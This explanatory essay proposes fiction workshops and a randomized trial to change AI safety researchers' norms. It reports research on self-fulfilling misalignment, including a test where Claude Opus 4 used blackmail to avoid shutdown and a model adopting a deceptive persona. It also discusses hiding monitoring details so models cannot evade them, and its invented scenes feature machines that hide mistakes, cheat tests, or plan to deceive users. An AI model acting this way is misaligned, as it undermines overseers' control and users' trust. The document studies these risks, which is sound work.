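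The company also decides whether its own warning thresholds have been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR could publicly disagree about the July models, but it had no power to decide whether a threshold had been met.

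### Who gets to imagine, and who gets to decide

*Speculation and the Design of Development* (Sengers, Williams and Khovanskaya, 2021) reviews criticisms from designers who think speculative design has its own problem with power. Pedro Oliveira and Luiza Prado argued that the field had dealt almost entirely with the problems of educated, middle-class Northern Europeans. They said its gloomy futures reflected a fear of losing privileges, while people elsewhere were already living in such conditions, and called the work "curiously apathetic and apolitical". Ahmed Ansari similarly argued that people in India think about the future because they have urgent problems to solve now. Matthew Kiem objected that speculative design stops at representing change and has no means of bringing it about.

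The criticism applies fairly well to a workshop for AI safety researchers at a wealthy company. They could spend an afternoon imagining a town where bakers can stop dangerous experiments, while the people who live near the company's data centers still have no say. It applies less well to extinction, which would also kill people in poorer countries. But researchers who take extinction seriously can still overlook how differently people experience the lesser harms that might come first.

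One response is participatory speculative design, in which designers invite people to help create a future instead of showing them a finished one. Pedro Gil Farias, Roy Bendor and Bregje van Eekelen examined this approach in *Social Dreaming Together* (2022). Sengers, Williams and Khovanskaya also note that designers working in formerly colonized countries have often made speculative design more participatory and practical. In AI safety, nurses who use a medical AI system could write the rules of the fictional society. This would probably make the story more realistic about hospitals, and safety researchers would have to answer the nurses' questions.

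People who help write the story gain no power over the real system, and they can even end up worse off. Sengers, Williams and Khovanskaya describe research by Austin Lord in Nepal, where developers offered local people the chance to invest in an infrastructure project, partly to reduce opposition to it. The investors gained a stake in the project's future but also took on some of its financial risk. Similarly, a company could invite critics to imagine better futures, then point to their participation when it released a model they had objected to.

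A workshop can serve mainly to make a company look good, which resembles the "human-washing" that Bo and colleagues warn against in research. Even if everyone involved is sincere and the participants question their assumptions, the company gets a reputation for being reflective whether or not it changes anything. Outsiders could more easily tell whether anything changed if the company announced in advance which decision the session might affect and later published what it decided.

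### Asking questions in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, developed a program in which a social scientist or philosopher spends time in a laboratory and regularly talks with researchers about decisions they are making. They discuss the opportunity or problem that prompted a decision, the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and the possible outcomes. Fisher first tried this in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. Later, the Socio-Technical Integration Research project placed doctoral students in about 20 laboratories in several countries, typically for 12 weeks.

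Fisher and colleagues documented changes in what researchers did as well as in what they said. For example, researchers handled and disposed of materials more safely and made different choices when designing experiments. This is stronger evidence of changed practice than the Husia and Reetar interviews provide. The researchers probably changed their practice partly because they were discussing choices they were about to make and had the authority to make. If a visitor's question persuaded a doctoral student to use a less hazardous chemical, the student could often switch that week.

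However, most of the changes were small and also suited the laboratory's aims. A visitor who questioned whether the laboratory should do the research at all would probably have had less success. The visitors also tended to record the results themselves, so they had some reason to notice changes that followed from their own questions.

At an AI company, such a visitor might ask a researcher choosing an evaluation why they had picked an automated test, what else they had considered and whose experience the test left out. Secrecy makes this harder than in a university, but METR's time at Anthropic lasted about as long as one of these laboratory stays. METR, which was measuring the pace of research, had to accept limits on its access and on what it could publish. A social scientist would probably face similar limits.

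A project could also combine fiction with Fisher's method. A fictional society might help a researcher notice an assumption that a visitor's routine questions would not reveal, and the visitor would still be there when the researcher next chose an evaluation.

### Putting the expectation in writing

A community can also state its norms openly and ask people to follow them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that claims to advance AI alignment. For example, researchers should commission at least one independent and hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim, publish failed results, and keep a record of what they do not know. Reviewers would score each principle as absent, partial or met.

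In Navaie's pilot study, none of the ten alignment papers cited independent verification of its main claim, though nine discussed residual risks or limitations. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone. The 95% confidence interval allows for a true rate of up to 27.8% of papers citing such verification. Even so, these researchers were mostly aware of the weaknesses in their evidence and said so in print, so another exercise in noticing weaknesses would add little. A conference that required independent checks would give them a reason to arrange some.

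A written code has an advantage over a story in establishing norms. If a funder adopts it, every applicant knows what the funder expects and knows that other applicants know it too. Navaie recognizes that nobody wants to go first, since a team that pays for hostile replication may publish more slowly than its rivals. He therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem for institutions to solve. This problem is milder than the one the AI companies face, because a large funder or conference could solve it for many researchers at once.

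The code would not necessarily make AI safety less developer-centric. A team could meet every principle with automated tests if other teams tried hard to break them. Navaie wants affected communities to be able to inspect and contest safety claims, but the principles deal much more with how to check evidence than with whose problems to study. A fictional society might be useful earlier, when people are deciding what the code should require.

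A company can withhold material and still meet the code's transparency principle if it lists what it is withholding, explains why, offers some route to access and says when it will reconsider. In its report on Anthropic, METR already does something like the first two. It includes a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and gives the company's reason for the redactions. The code could make such disclosures routine, but it would not give outsiders the withheld evidence.

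### Why permission to object is not enough

All these approaches could tempt a company to treat its culture as a product it can buy. Kroll and colleagues warn against this. They argue that a safety culture grows out of an organization's history, incentives and distribution of power, and they draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. A safety culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's success depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a large one.

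(Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, so many safety researchers will disagree with them about what matters most. Their point about organizations does not depend on that dispute.)

The *Challenger* disaster is their clearest example. Before the space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather would make the rockets more likely to fail, but pressure at NASA and its contractor meant the launch went ahead anyway. In a more recent case, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

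Companies sometimes appoint an official critic to prevent this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which playing devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a formality. This is a problem for Navaie's code, which recommends devil's advocates, and for fictional societies too. If a facilitator presents Velm as an exercise in thinking differently, participants can discuss it seriously and still treat every resulting objection as part of the exercise.

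Kroll and colleagues think critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They also say an organization should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that people do not have to argue the case each time. For instance, before its next test of AI agents, a company could decide that any sign of unauthorized communication will stop the test, and give the staff on call the authority to stop it without asking anyone. A story like Velm might help the company see why it needs such a rule, but only its leaders can adopt the rule and accept the delays it causes.

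## Can stories written for people change the AI systems trained on them?

Stories about AI could change how AI systems behave, because language models learn from published text. Photo editors and web browsers don't, so they would have behaved the same even if Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues had posted Husia and Reetar all over the internet. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. They then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

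A story about the town of Velm could therefore influence the kind of machine it was meant to make people consider. The main worry, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment, is that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power may become more likely to do the same. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, calls it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. Several groups tested the idea in 2026.

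### Four models and their reading

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, including mock research papers, news articles and film plots. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

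The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions about what it would do as an AI in an imagined situation. Each question offered two actions, and the misalignment score is the percentage of times the model picked the worse one. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals.

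| Text about AI | Score before post-training | Score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad behavior | 51% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good behavior | 9% | 9% |

(The last column is for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

The documents about good behavior made a big difference, and post-training only narrowed the gap between the first and last models from 36 percentage points to 25. The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear, because 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% a model would score by guessing at random. After post-training, the model trained with extra bad examples even did better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing examples of bad behavior early may make it easier for later training to correct.

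But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of training, the scores rose to 67% or more and stayed above 42% after post-training. Someone who publishes a story can't control at what stage of training a company uses it.

The researchers had written thousands of documents about the situation in each question, so the models might simply have learned the answers. To check this, the researchers also tested them on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. The good examples still reduced the score from 40% to 6%, so they did affect answers about new situations, but the bad examples made no difference. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and picking the right letter is weak evidence of how an AI agent would behave with access to real computers.

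### How much text would a workshop add?

Each set of extra documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 1% of the training text. Suppose a workshop publishes a 2,000-word story, which is roughly 2,700 tokens. To match the extra documents, it would take

$$\frac{5{,}500{,}000{,}000}{2{,}700} \approx 2{,}000{,}000$$

such stories. Adding the documents late required only about 500 million tokens, but that is still nearly 200,000 stories. The most capable models also learn from far more text than these small ones did, so a single story would make up an even smaller share.

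Fiction also seems to be a relatively inefficient way to influence a model. Tice and colleagues tried classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being. Both did much worse than the documents about AI in dangerous situations. One possible reason is that stories contain many words about scenery and other characters. Another is that the documents resembled the test questions. A story about daily life in Velm would be much more like the fiction than those documents.

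However, published safety research has already affected at least one model in an unwanted way. Transformer reports that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts Anthropic had released from its own deception research. Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop this. An expert who spoke to the AI Futures Project thought such material was more worrying than general stories about AI, because it names a specific model that a later model might identify with.

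### What AI companies found

Anthropic has publicly blamed stories for a test result in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company thinks this behavior came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a Claude model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that, outside its trained role, it fell back on general expectations about AI. The researchers then trained models on about 12,000 artificial stories, or 30 million tokens, in which AI systems behaved well and the narration explained their reasons. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations,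 and they did not target blackmail. Adding the stories to other training documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by factors of 1.3 to 3, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later stages of training.

This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because training on new stories could reduce the behavior whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know what made the stories work. The stories emphasized psychological health, for example by showing an AI that set boundaries and stayed calm, but the researchers accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

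*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reports weaker results. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good examples from Tice and colleagues, a second copy on the bad examples, and a third on neither. They then taught all three to reason through problems. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly led to similar behavior, and on one test the bad examples led to better behavior. When the models acted as agents, there was no significant difference overall. OpenAI described these results as preliminary.

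One possible explanation is that later training easily overrides what a model learns from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a charter based on fairness. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the practice examples instead favored the cheapest crew over the charter, this fell to 13%, though the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

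The three sets of results may be compatible because the later training differed. Anthropic's also rewarded harmless behavior, as the stories did. OpenAI's had little to do with safety, and some of the practice examples in the trading world encouraged the opposite behavior. If this explains the results, stories about AI would matter most where a company's own training encourages the same behavior or doesn't address it. This is a guess, since the experiments also used different models and documents.

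### Dystopias, neutral societies and good examples

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some reason to think that neutrally written stories about people, like those set in Husia and Reetar, can affect AI models trained on them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people helping one another, none of which contained an AI. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character who had been insulted began giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user was rude, compared with 0.9% when none of the stories showed this behavior.

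The characters' unspoken attitudes also affected the models. In another experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested either pleasure or dislike. A model trained on the stories with pleasure chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time, compared with 16% for one trained on the stories with dislike. So a writer who avoids judging a society can still convey attitudes that a model picks up.

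The assistant also picked up more habits from characters who resembled it. In one comparison, it copied a helpful character's odd habit about 50% of the time and a dismissive character's about 10% of the time. If this holds more generally, a robot villain could do less harm than a pleasant, competent technician in Velm who secretly restarts the machine after the baker goes home. But the technician might make a much better story for safety researchers, who could recognize themselves in the character.

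These effects came from training a finished model directly on thousands of similar stories, so they do not show that one story among billions of web pages would affect a model. But they suggest that designers cannot judge a story's safety only by whether its setting is grim.

Designers could instead write stories in which AI systems behave well. Ed Finn's *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) discusses how to improve the "imagination diet" of AI models. Such stories can still include danger, since in many of the good examples used by Tice and colleagues, an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it. But the reason for using speculative design was to have human readers work things out for themselves, and a story that always shows the right choice leaves them less to work out. Somebody also has to decide what good behavior is. In Anthropic's case the developer decided, because its stories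 portrayed AI that followed the company's own written principles.

### Should designers keep their stories private?

A team could keep its story out of almost all training data by handing it out only on paper. This would also limit the shared exposure that helps to change norms, because people outside the room would not know that their colleagues had read it. Other researchers could not easily repeat the study with the same materials, and outsiders could not object to how the story portrayed them, even though the project is meant to question the authority of insiders.

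AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes the strongest case against withholding stories about AI. The forecasters argue that post-training influences a model's values more than pretraining does, and that anything they write is "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AI. They think one more story does far more good by getting people to think about the future than it does harm as training data. If the problem turns out to be serious, they want AI companies to clean their training data, because nobody could organize the whole world to stop discussing AI.

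Thousands of writers could each truthfully make the "drop in the ocean" argument, yet together they produced much of the text whose removal lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 31%. With so many contributors, a workshop would achieve little by withholding its own story. A company can do more because it can remove or label everyone's stories, or add good examples of its own.

The loss of open discussion from withholding everything would therefore probably outweigh the benefit. Designers could take a few narrower precautions that would restrict discussion much less. They could give their machines invented names, so that a later model is less likely to identify with them. They could also leave out accurate details of how companies monitor AI agents. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, told Transformer that models without knowledge of security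 measures would have to work out how to evade them on their own, and might give themselves away by making mistakes. The story of the baker doesn't need those details. A tabletop exercise for a company's security staff may need them, and its organizers would have good reason to keep that material private.

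## How could the method be built and tested for AI safety researchers?

Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues started with complaints from open source forums and turned them into fictional societies, and the same order would work for AI safety. The three societies described below (Ondry, Quarrin and Tessel) are illustrations invented for this reference. Nobody has tried them on AI safety researchers, and a team doing this properly would probably replace many of the details.

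### Choosing a norm that people can act on

A team working on AI safety could search LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum for complaints. It should also search places where the field's critics write, since people who feel unwelcome on a forum may not complain there. And it would need to interview employees of AI companies, because they can't post much of what bothers them.

The interviews by Bo and colleagues already contain suitable complaints. A policy manager at a nonprofit objected to the belief that "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about", because companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. An industry researcher described an "obsession with a single metric". A governance researcher said there was very little evidence about AI's effects on people.

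The complaint about the best scientists raises the question of who decides that a model is safe enough to release. This is a good subject for a fictional society, but it needs narrowing because safety researchers don't control releases. A safety team does have some control over its evaluation plans, which affect what evidence the company's leaders see and who gets a chance to object. So the norm to question might be "When we plan an evaluation, the people who build the model decide what counts as safe enough", which a team could stop following next week.

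The designers would then have to check that this is a norm. They could use a short survey to ask researchers whether they think outsiders should have a say in evaluation plans, and to estimate how many of their colleagues would agree. If most say yes but expect their colleagues to say no, a session can show them that they already agree. If most think the builders should decide, and know that their colleagues think so too, a session would have to change their minds about outsiders having a say, which is harder, and they may have good reasons to keep their view.

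### Ondry, Quarrin and Tessel

In the fictional societies of Ondry and Quarrin, builders do not decide whether their own machines are safe enough, though for different reasons. Ondrians believe that anyone who might get hurt has a right to refuse the risk. People in Quarrin don't trust anyone's good intentions, so they make builders pay for failures. In a third society, Tessel, builders do make this decision, and the arrangement works.

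| Question | Ondry | Quarrin | Tessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a machine is safe? | A panel of people it could hurt | Outside assessors, with the developer's money at stake | The builders |
| Do the best scientists know best? | Skill gives nobody the right to endanger others | Skilled builders are also good at hiding faults | Yes, and they have earned people's trust over decades |
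| What do people think of test scores? | Panels would rather watch the machine at work | Assessors win money for faults the scores miss | Builders distrust their own scores and look inside the machine |
| How do they learn about effects on people? | Panel members describe their own lives | Victims' claims leave a record | They mostly don't |
| What does the system cost? | Delay, and panels that a charming machine can fool | Small developers give up, and assessors ignore faults that don't pay | Outsiders cannot tell when the builders are wrong |

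Each society also needs a scene from ordinary life. In Ondry, Ilse has built the Almoner, a machine that decides when to move patients between hospital wards. She has to persuade a licensing panel of two nurses, a porter, a man on dialysis and a woman who lives beside the building that houses the machine. Ilse presents excellent test scores, but the porter asks what happens if the Almoner reverses its decision when a patient is already in the elevator, and her team hasn't considered that case. She fixes the fault in an afternoon, but the panel does not meet again until spring. On the way home, she works out how many patients the machine would have helped over the winter. She also remembers that last year's machine was so polite that the panel licensed it within an hour, and that it turned out to have been hiding its mistakes.

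A developer in Quarrin must hand over a bond, a large sum that goes to the victims if the machine harms anyone in its first ten years. Outside assessors receive a tenth of the bond for each serious fault they find before release, and they are the most admired people in the country. At four in the morning, after three nights of trying, nineteen-year-old Teo gets a grain-barge routing machine to cheat. By breakfast there is a crowd outside his mother's house. Teo had also noticed that the barge crews could no longer navigate without the machine, but he left this out of his report because there is no prize for it. The bond is also useless if a machine kills everyone who could claim it, which nobody in Quarrin likes to discuss.

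Maren is the youngest builder in Tessel. On the morning of a release, she looks inside a machine that helps ferry pilots and finds that it is planning much further ahead than its work requires. The master builder cancels the release before lunch. The pilots, who have tested the machine for a month and love it, are furious. Maren later proves that the machine was preparing to deceive them in a way they would never have noticed. That same week, an elderly pilot writes to the workshop for the third time to say that the machine's warnings disappear before he can read them. The master builder puts the letter in a drawer because its author isn't a builder.

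Tessel offers participants a defense of the usual arrangement, which Husia and Reetar lacked. A safety researcher could read about Maren and conclude that the people who understand a model should judge it. That would be a good result, as long as the researcher has also thought about the drawer.

The writers could check their neutrality by asking about ten readers which society they think the writers prefer. The draft is probably good enough if the guesses split fairly evenly, but it needs rewriting if eight out of ten name Ondry. Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues got informal feedback on their drafts from a few contributors, and left some details open to provoke questions. The writers could likewise leave open who would sit on Ondry's panel for a machine that could hurt people in other countries.

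### Two hours with a team

Eight colleagues would take part together, because a norm depends on what people believe about one another. They should include technical researchers, people who work on policy or with users, and at least one person with the authority to change an evaluation plan. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) offers a precedent for mixing ranks. Its researchers were studying AI agents that stand in for managers, and they brought managers and workers into the same two-hour workshop to make room for debate about power. An exercise before the fiction writing helped participants recall conflicts and unspoken power relations from their own work. A session on AI safety could start the same way:

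| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 15 | Each person recalls a real disagreement about whether a system was ready |
| 60 | The team reads about the three societies, in an order that varies between teams; after each one, people write down their reactions before anyone speaks |
| 15 | Each person argues for the society they like least |
| 20 | The team discusses its own next evaluation plan |
| 10 | Everyone votes anonymously on whether outsiders should have a say in the plan, and the team sees the result |

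If participants write before they talk, one early joke is less likely to set the tone. The vote may be the most important part of the session, because it shows people what their colleagues think without anyone having to go first. Including senior people is both an advantage and a risk, since a manager who calls Ondry silly in the first five minutes could end the discussion. The facilitator could ask managers to speak last.

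No one may use a story to estimate how likely something is. If someone argues that citizens' panels are easy to fool because the panel in the fictional society of Ondry was fooled, the facilitator asks for a real case.

The team also writes down each safety concern as a question for hazard analysis, rather than trying to settle it during the session. Each question has a named person who has to answer it by a certain date. After reading about the Almoner, for instance, a team might ask who outside the company its next test could harm, and how those people would reach someone able to stop the test. The analyst can decide that a question isn't worth pursuing, but has to tell the team why.

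### What should the trial compare?

Any team that spends two hours discussing who should judge safety might change its plans, even without Ondry. So some teams should discuss the same question without any fiction. Others should read and discuss a standard scenario forecast, such as the part of *AI 2027* where a company must decide whether to keep using a system it doesn't trust. This would show whether strange societies add anything to the kind of story that safety researchers already read. All the teams would get the same two hours, facilitators, opening exercise, final vote and rule about passing on concerns, so that an effect of the vote, for example, isn't mistaken for an effect of the fiction.

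The researchers should assign whole teams at random to the three groups, or "arms", of the trial. If they assigned individuals, someone in the discussion arm would soon hear about Ondry from a colleague. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives this kind of contamination as one reason to randomize clusters of people instead of individuals. Even separate teams in one office may talk, so assigning the whole office to one arm would be safer, though this leaves fewer units to compare.

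The arms also need a similar mix of backgrounds. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while the averages for academics and engineers were both above 3.2 (higher numbers mean more agreement). If most of the university teams ended up in one arm by chance, the experimenters could mistake a difference that existed before the session for an effect of it.

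### Measuring opinions, expectations and plans

To tell whether a norm has changed, the researchers have to ask participants separately about their own opinions and what they think their colleagues believe. *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* did this at five points in time, using the example of playing the piano through headphones to avoid disturbing others. One statement began "I am deeply convinced that I should", and its counterpart began "The others believe that I should". Beliefs about other people changed faster than personal convictions. A questionnaire on the day of the session might therefore pick up new beliefs about colleagues but miss a slower change in private opinion.

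*Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia* used a simpler format, based on Bicchieri's account of norms. Villagers thought of ten people in their village and said how many would report that their household always uses a latrine, and how many would say people should use one because it is right. Members of a safety team could similarly say how many of their seven colleagues would invite an outsider to comment on an evaluation plan, and how many think the respondent ought to do so.

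In a team this small, the researchers can compare each member's guess with the colleagues' private answers. Suppose five of Ana's seven colleagues want outsiders to have a say, and she guesses two before the session and four after it. Nobody's private opinion has changed, but her error has shrunk from three people to one, and she has less reason to keep quiet.

People asked to guess others' opinions may still report their own. In *Moderators of peer influence effects for adolescents' smoking and vaping norms*, researchers paid school pupils whose answers matched the most common answer in their year group, which gave them a reason to consider what most others would say. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* describes an experiment that also rewarded participants for accurate guesses about what others thought they ought to do. A few dollars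 may not motivate someone at an AI company, but a donation to a charity of their choice might.

The most important measure is whether the team's evaluation plans change. Two people who don't know which session a team attended could compare a plan from before the session with one from six months later. They would check whether the newer plan gives anyone outside the development team a chance to object, uses evidence from people, and names someone who can stop the test. If a company refuses to show its plans to outsiders, an employee from another department could do these checks.

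To avoid waiting six months for a first sign of changed behavior, the researchers could also give each team $2,000 at the end of the session to spend on more automated tests, interviews with users or an outside assessor. Observers could then watch each team make a real decision, as they did with the shared stereo in Paluck's Rwandan experiment.

### How many people would the trial need?

The answer depends mainly on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. They can express it as $d$, the difference between the averages of two arms divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the number of people in each arm as approximately

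$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 63 people per arm for $d = 0.5$ (a more exact calculation gives 64) and about 175 for $d = 0.3$.

These figures treat everyone as independent, but members of a team resemble and influence one another, so eight teammates provide less information than eight strangers. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* points out that answers can become correlated even when researchers assign people individually and then treat them in groups. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by the design effect

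$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the size of a team and $\rho$, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. With teams of 8 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, so the 128 people in a two-arm trial become about 218.

| Difference to detect | Arms | No correlation | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 128 | 173 | 218 |
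| 0.5 | 3 | 192 | 260 | 327 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 350 | 473 | 595 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 525 | 709 | 893 |

Nobody knows the right correlation for AI safety teams. Naqvi and colleagues say the correlation usually lies between 0.01 and 0.10 for teaching in the health professions. The healthcare trial in *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care* used 0.037, a value taken from a study of Italian public servants. The Vietnamese trial in *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression* used 0.05 as a cautious choice.

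Even a correlation of 0.1 could be too low for this trial, because the session is supposed to teach teammates what the others think. If it succeeds, their answers about one another will converge, and the researchers may need more teams to detect its effect. At a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.1 and the required sample would rise from 128 people to 397.

### Is the field large enough?

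In 2025, roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at organizations focused on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out many academics and others who work on safety elsewhere. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, which would put it near 750 by late 2026.

A three-arm trial able to detect a difference of 0.5 would need 327 people, or three in ten of the 2025 total. If a fifth dropped out within six months, the researchers would have to start with about 410. Bo and colleagues got only 93 people to answer a survey, which is a much smaller commitment than a trial. To detect a difference of 0.3, the trial would need about four-fifths of the field, before allowing for dropouts.

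A difference of 0.3 is the more realistic target. Fiction and plain discussion are both active ways of teaching, and Naqvi and colleagues report that the difference between two such methods is often only 0.1 to 0.3. If the true difference is 0.3, a trial designed to detect 0.5 has only about a 40% chance of finding it.

The evaluation plans are the best measure of a changed norm but the hardest for the trial to test, because each team of eight writes only one. Fourteen teams per arm would provide enough people for the questionnaires (at $d = 0.5$) but only 14 plans per arm. Suppose a fifth of the teams changed their plans after a plain discussion. Roughly two-thirds would have to do so after the fiction for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fiction only doubled the rate to two-fifths, the trial would need about 79 teams per arm, or more than 1,200 people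 for two arms.

One option is to recruit newcomers. Training programs in technical AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026, and fellows arrive in groups, which makes them convenient to recruit. But most fellows can't change anyone's evaluation plan, and the people who can are busy. MATS Research, which runs one of these programs, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Asking these researchers for two hours, and for more time six months later, takes time away from safety work.

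A pilot would be a sensible start. Naqvi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 12 people per group. Two teams of eight in each arm would satisfy it, for a total of 48 people. The pilot could show whether companies will let anyone check their plans, how many participants drop out, and whether readers find the societies neutral. It would be too small to estimate the effect reliably, so the researchers shouldn't use its result to decide the size of the main trial.

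After that, several organizations could run the same sessions over a year or two and pool the results, which is another reason to publish the stories. Asking participants the same questions before the session would also reduce the number of people needed. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier answers can reduce that number by about a third. The researchers could also drop the scenario forecast from the first trial, since the fiction has to work better than plain discussion, which is cheaper.

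### Results that would count against the method

The researchers should write down in advance which results would count as failure, because afterwards almost any reaction to a story can look like reflection. The most damaging result would be that fiction works no better than plain discussion, because teams can hold a discussion without spending weeks inventing a fictional society like Quarrin.

However, the trial would have to be large to show that they work equally well. With the equivalent of 64 independent people in each group, the researchers could estimate the difference only to within about 0.35. If they found no difference, they could rule out an advantage of 0.5 for the fiction but not one of 0.3. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that narrowing the margin to 0.2 takes 193 people per group, and allowing for teams would increase this number.

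Some results would show that only part of the method works. If private opinions changed but people's guesses about their colleagues' opinions didn't, the fiction would have caused reflection without shifting the norm. If the guesses became equally accurate in all three arms, the anonymous vote was probably responsible, and teams could hold one in ten minutes without reading anything. If opinions and guesses both changed but the evaluation plans hadn't changed six months later, the session would have affected what people say about safety but not how they work on it.

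The stories could also distort people's judgment. To test for this, each participant could estimate the chance of a specific failure, such as an AI agent escaping from a test within the next year, before and after the session. Ondry, Quarrin and Tessel contain no evidence about this, so if estimates rose more after the fiction than after plain discussion, the stories would be causing distortion. Hazard analysts could also rate the questions that teams passed on, without knowing which group each came from. If the fiction teams' questions were no more useful than the others', the method would lose one of its main justifications.

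If some participants became more confident that developers should decide, that would not count against the method. It would be more worrying if almost everyone ended up preferring Ondry, including people who had started out on the developers' side. They might have found good reasons to change their minds, or the writers might have made Ondry too appealing. To tell which, the researchers could ask participants to write the best case they can for Tessel and have people who favor developer authority grade it. Poor grades would mean the session had worked mainly as advocacy.
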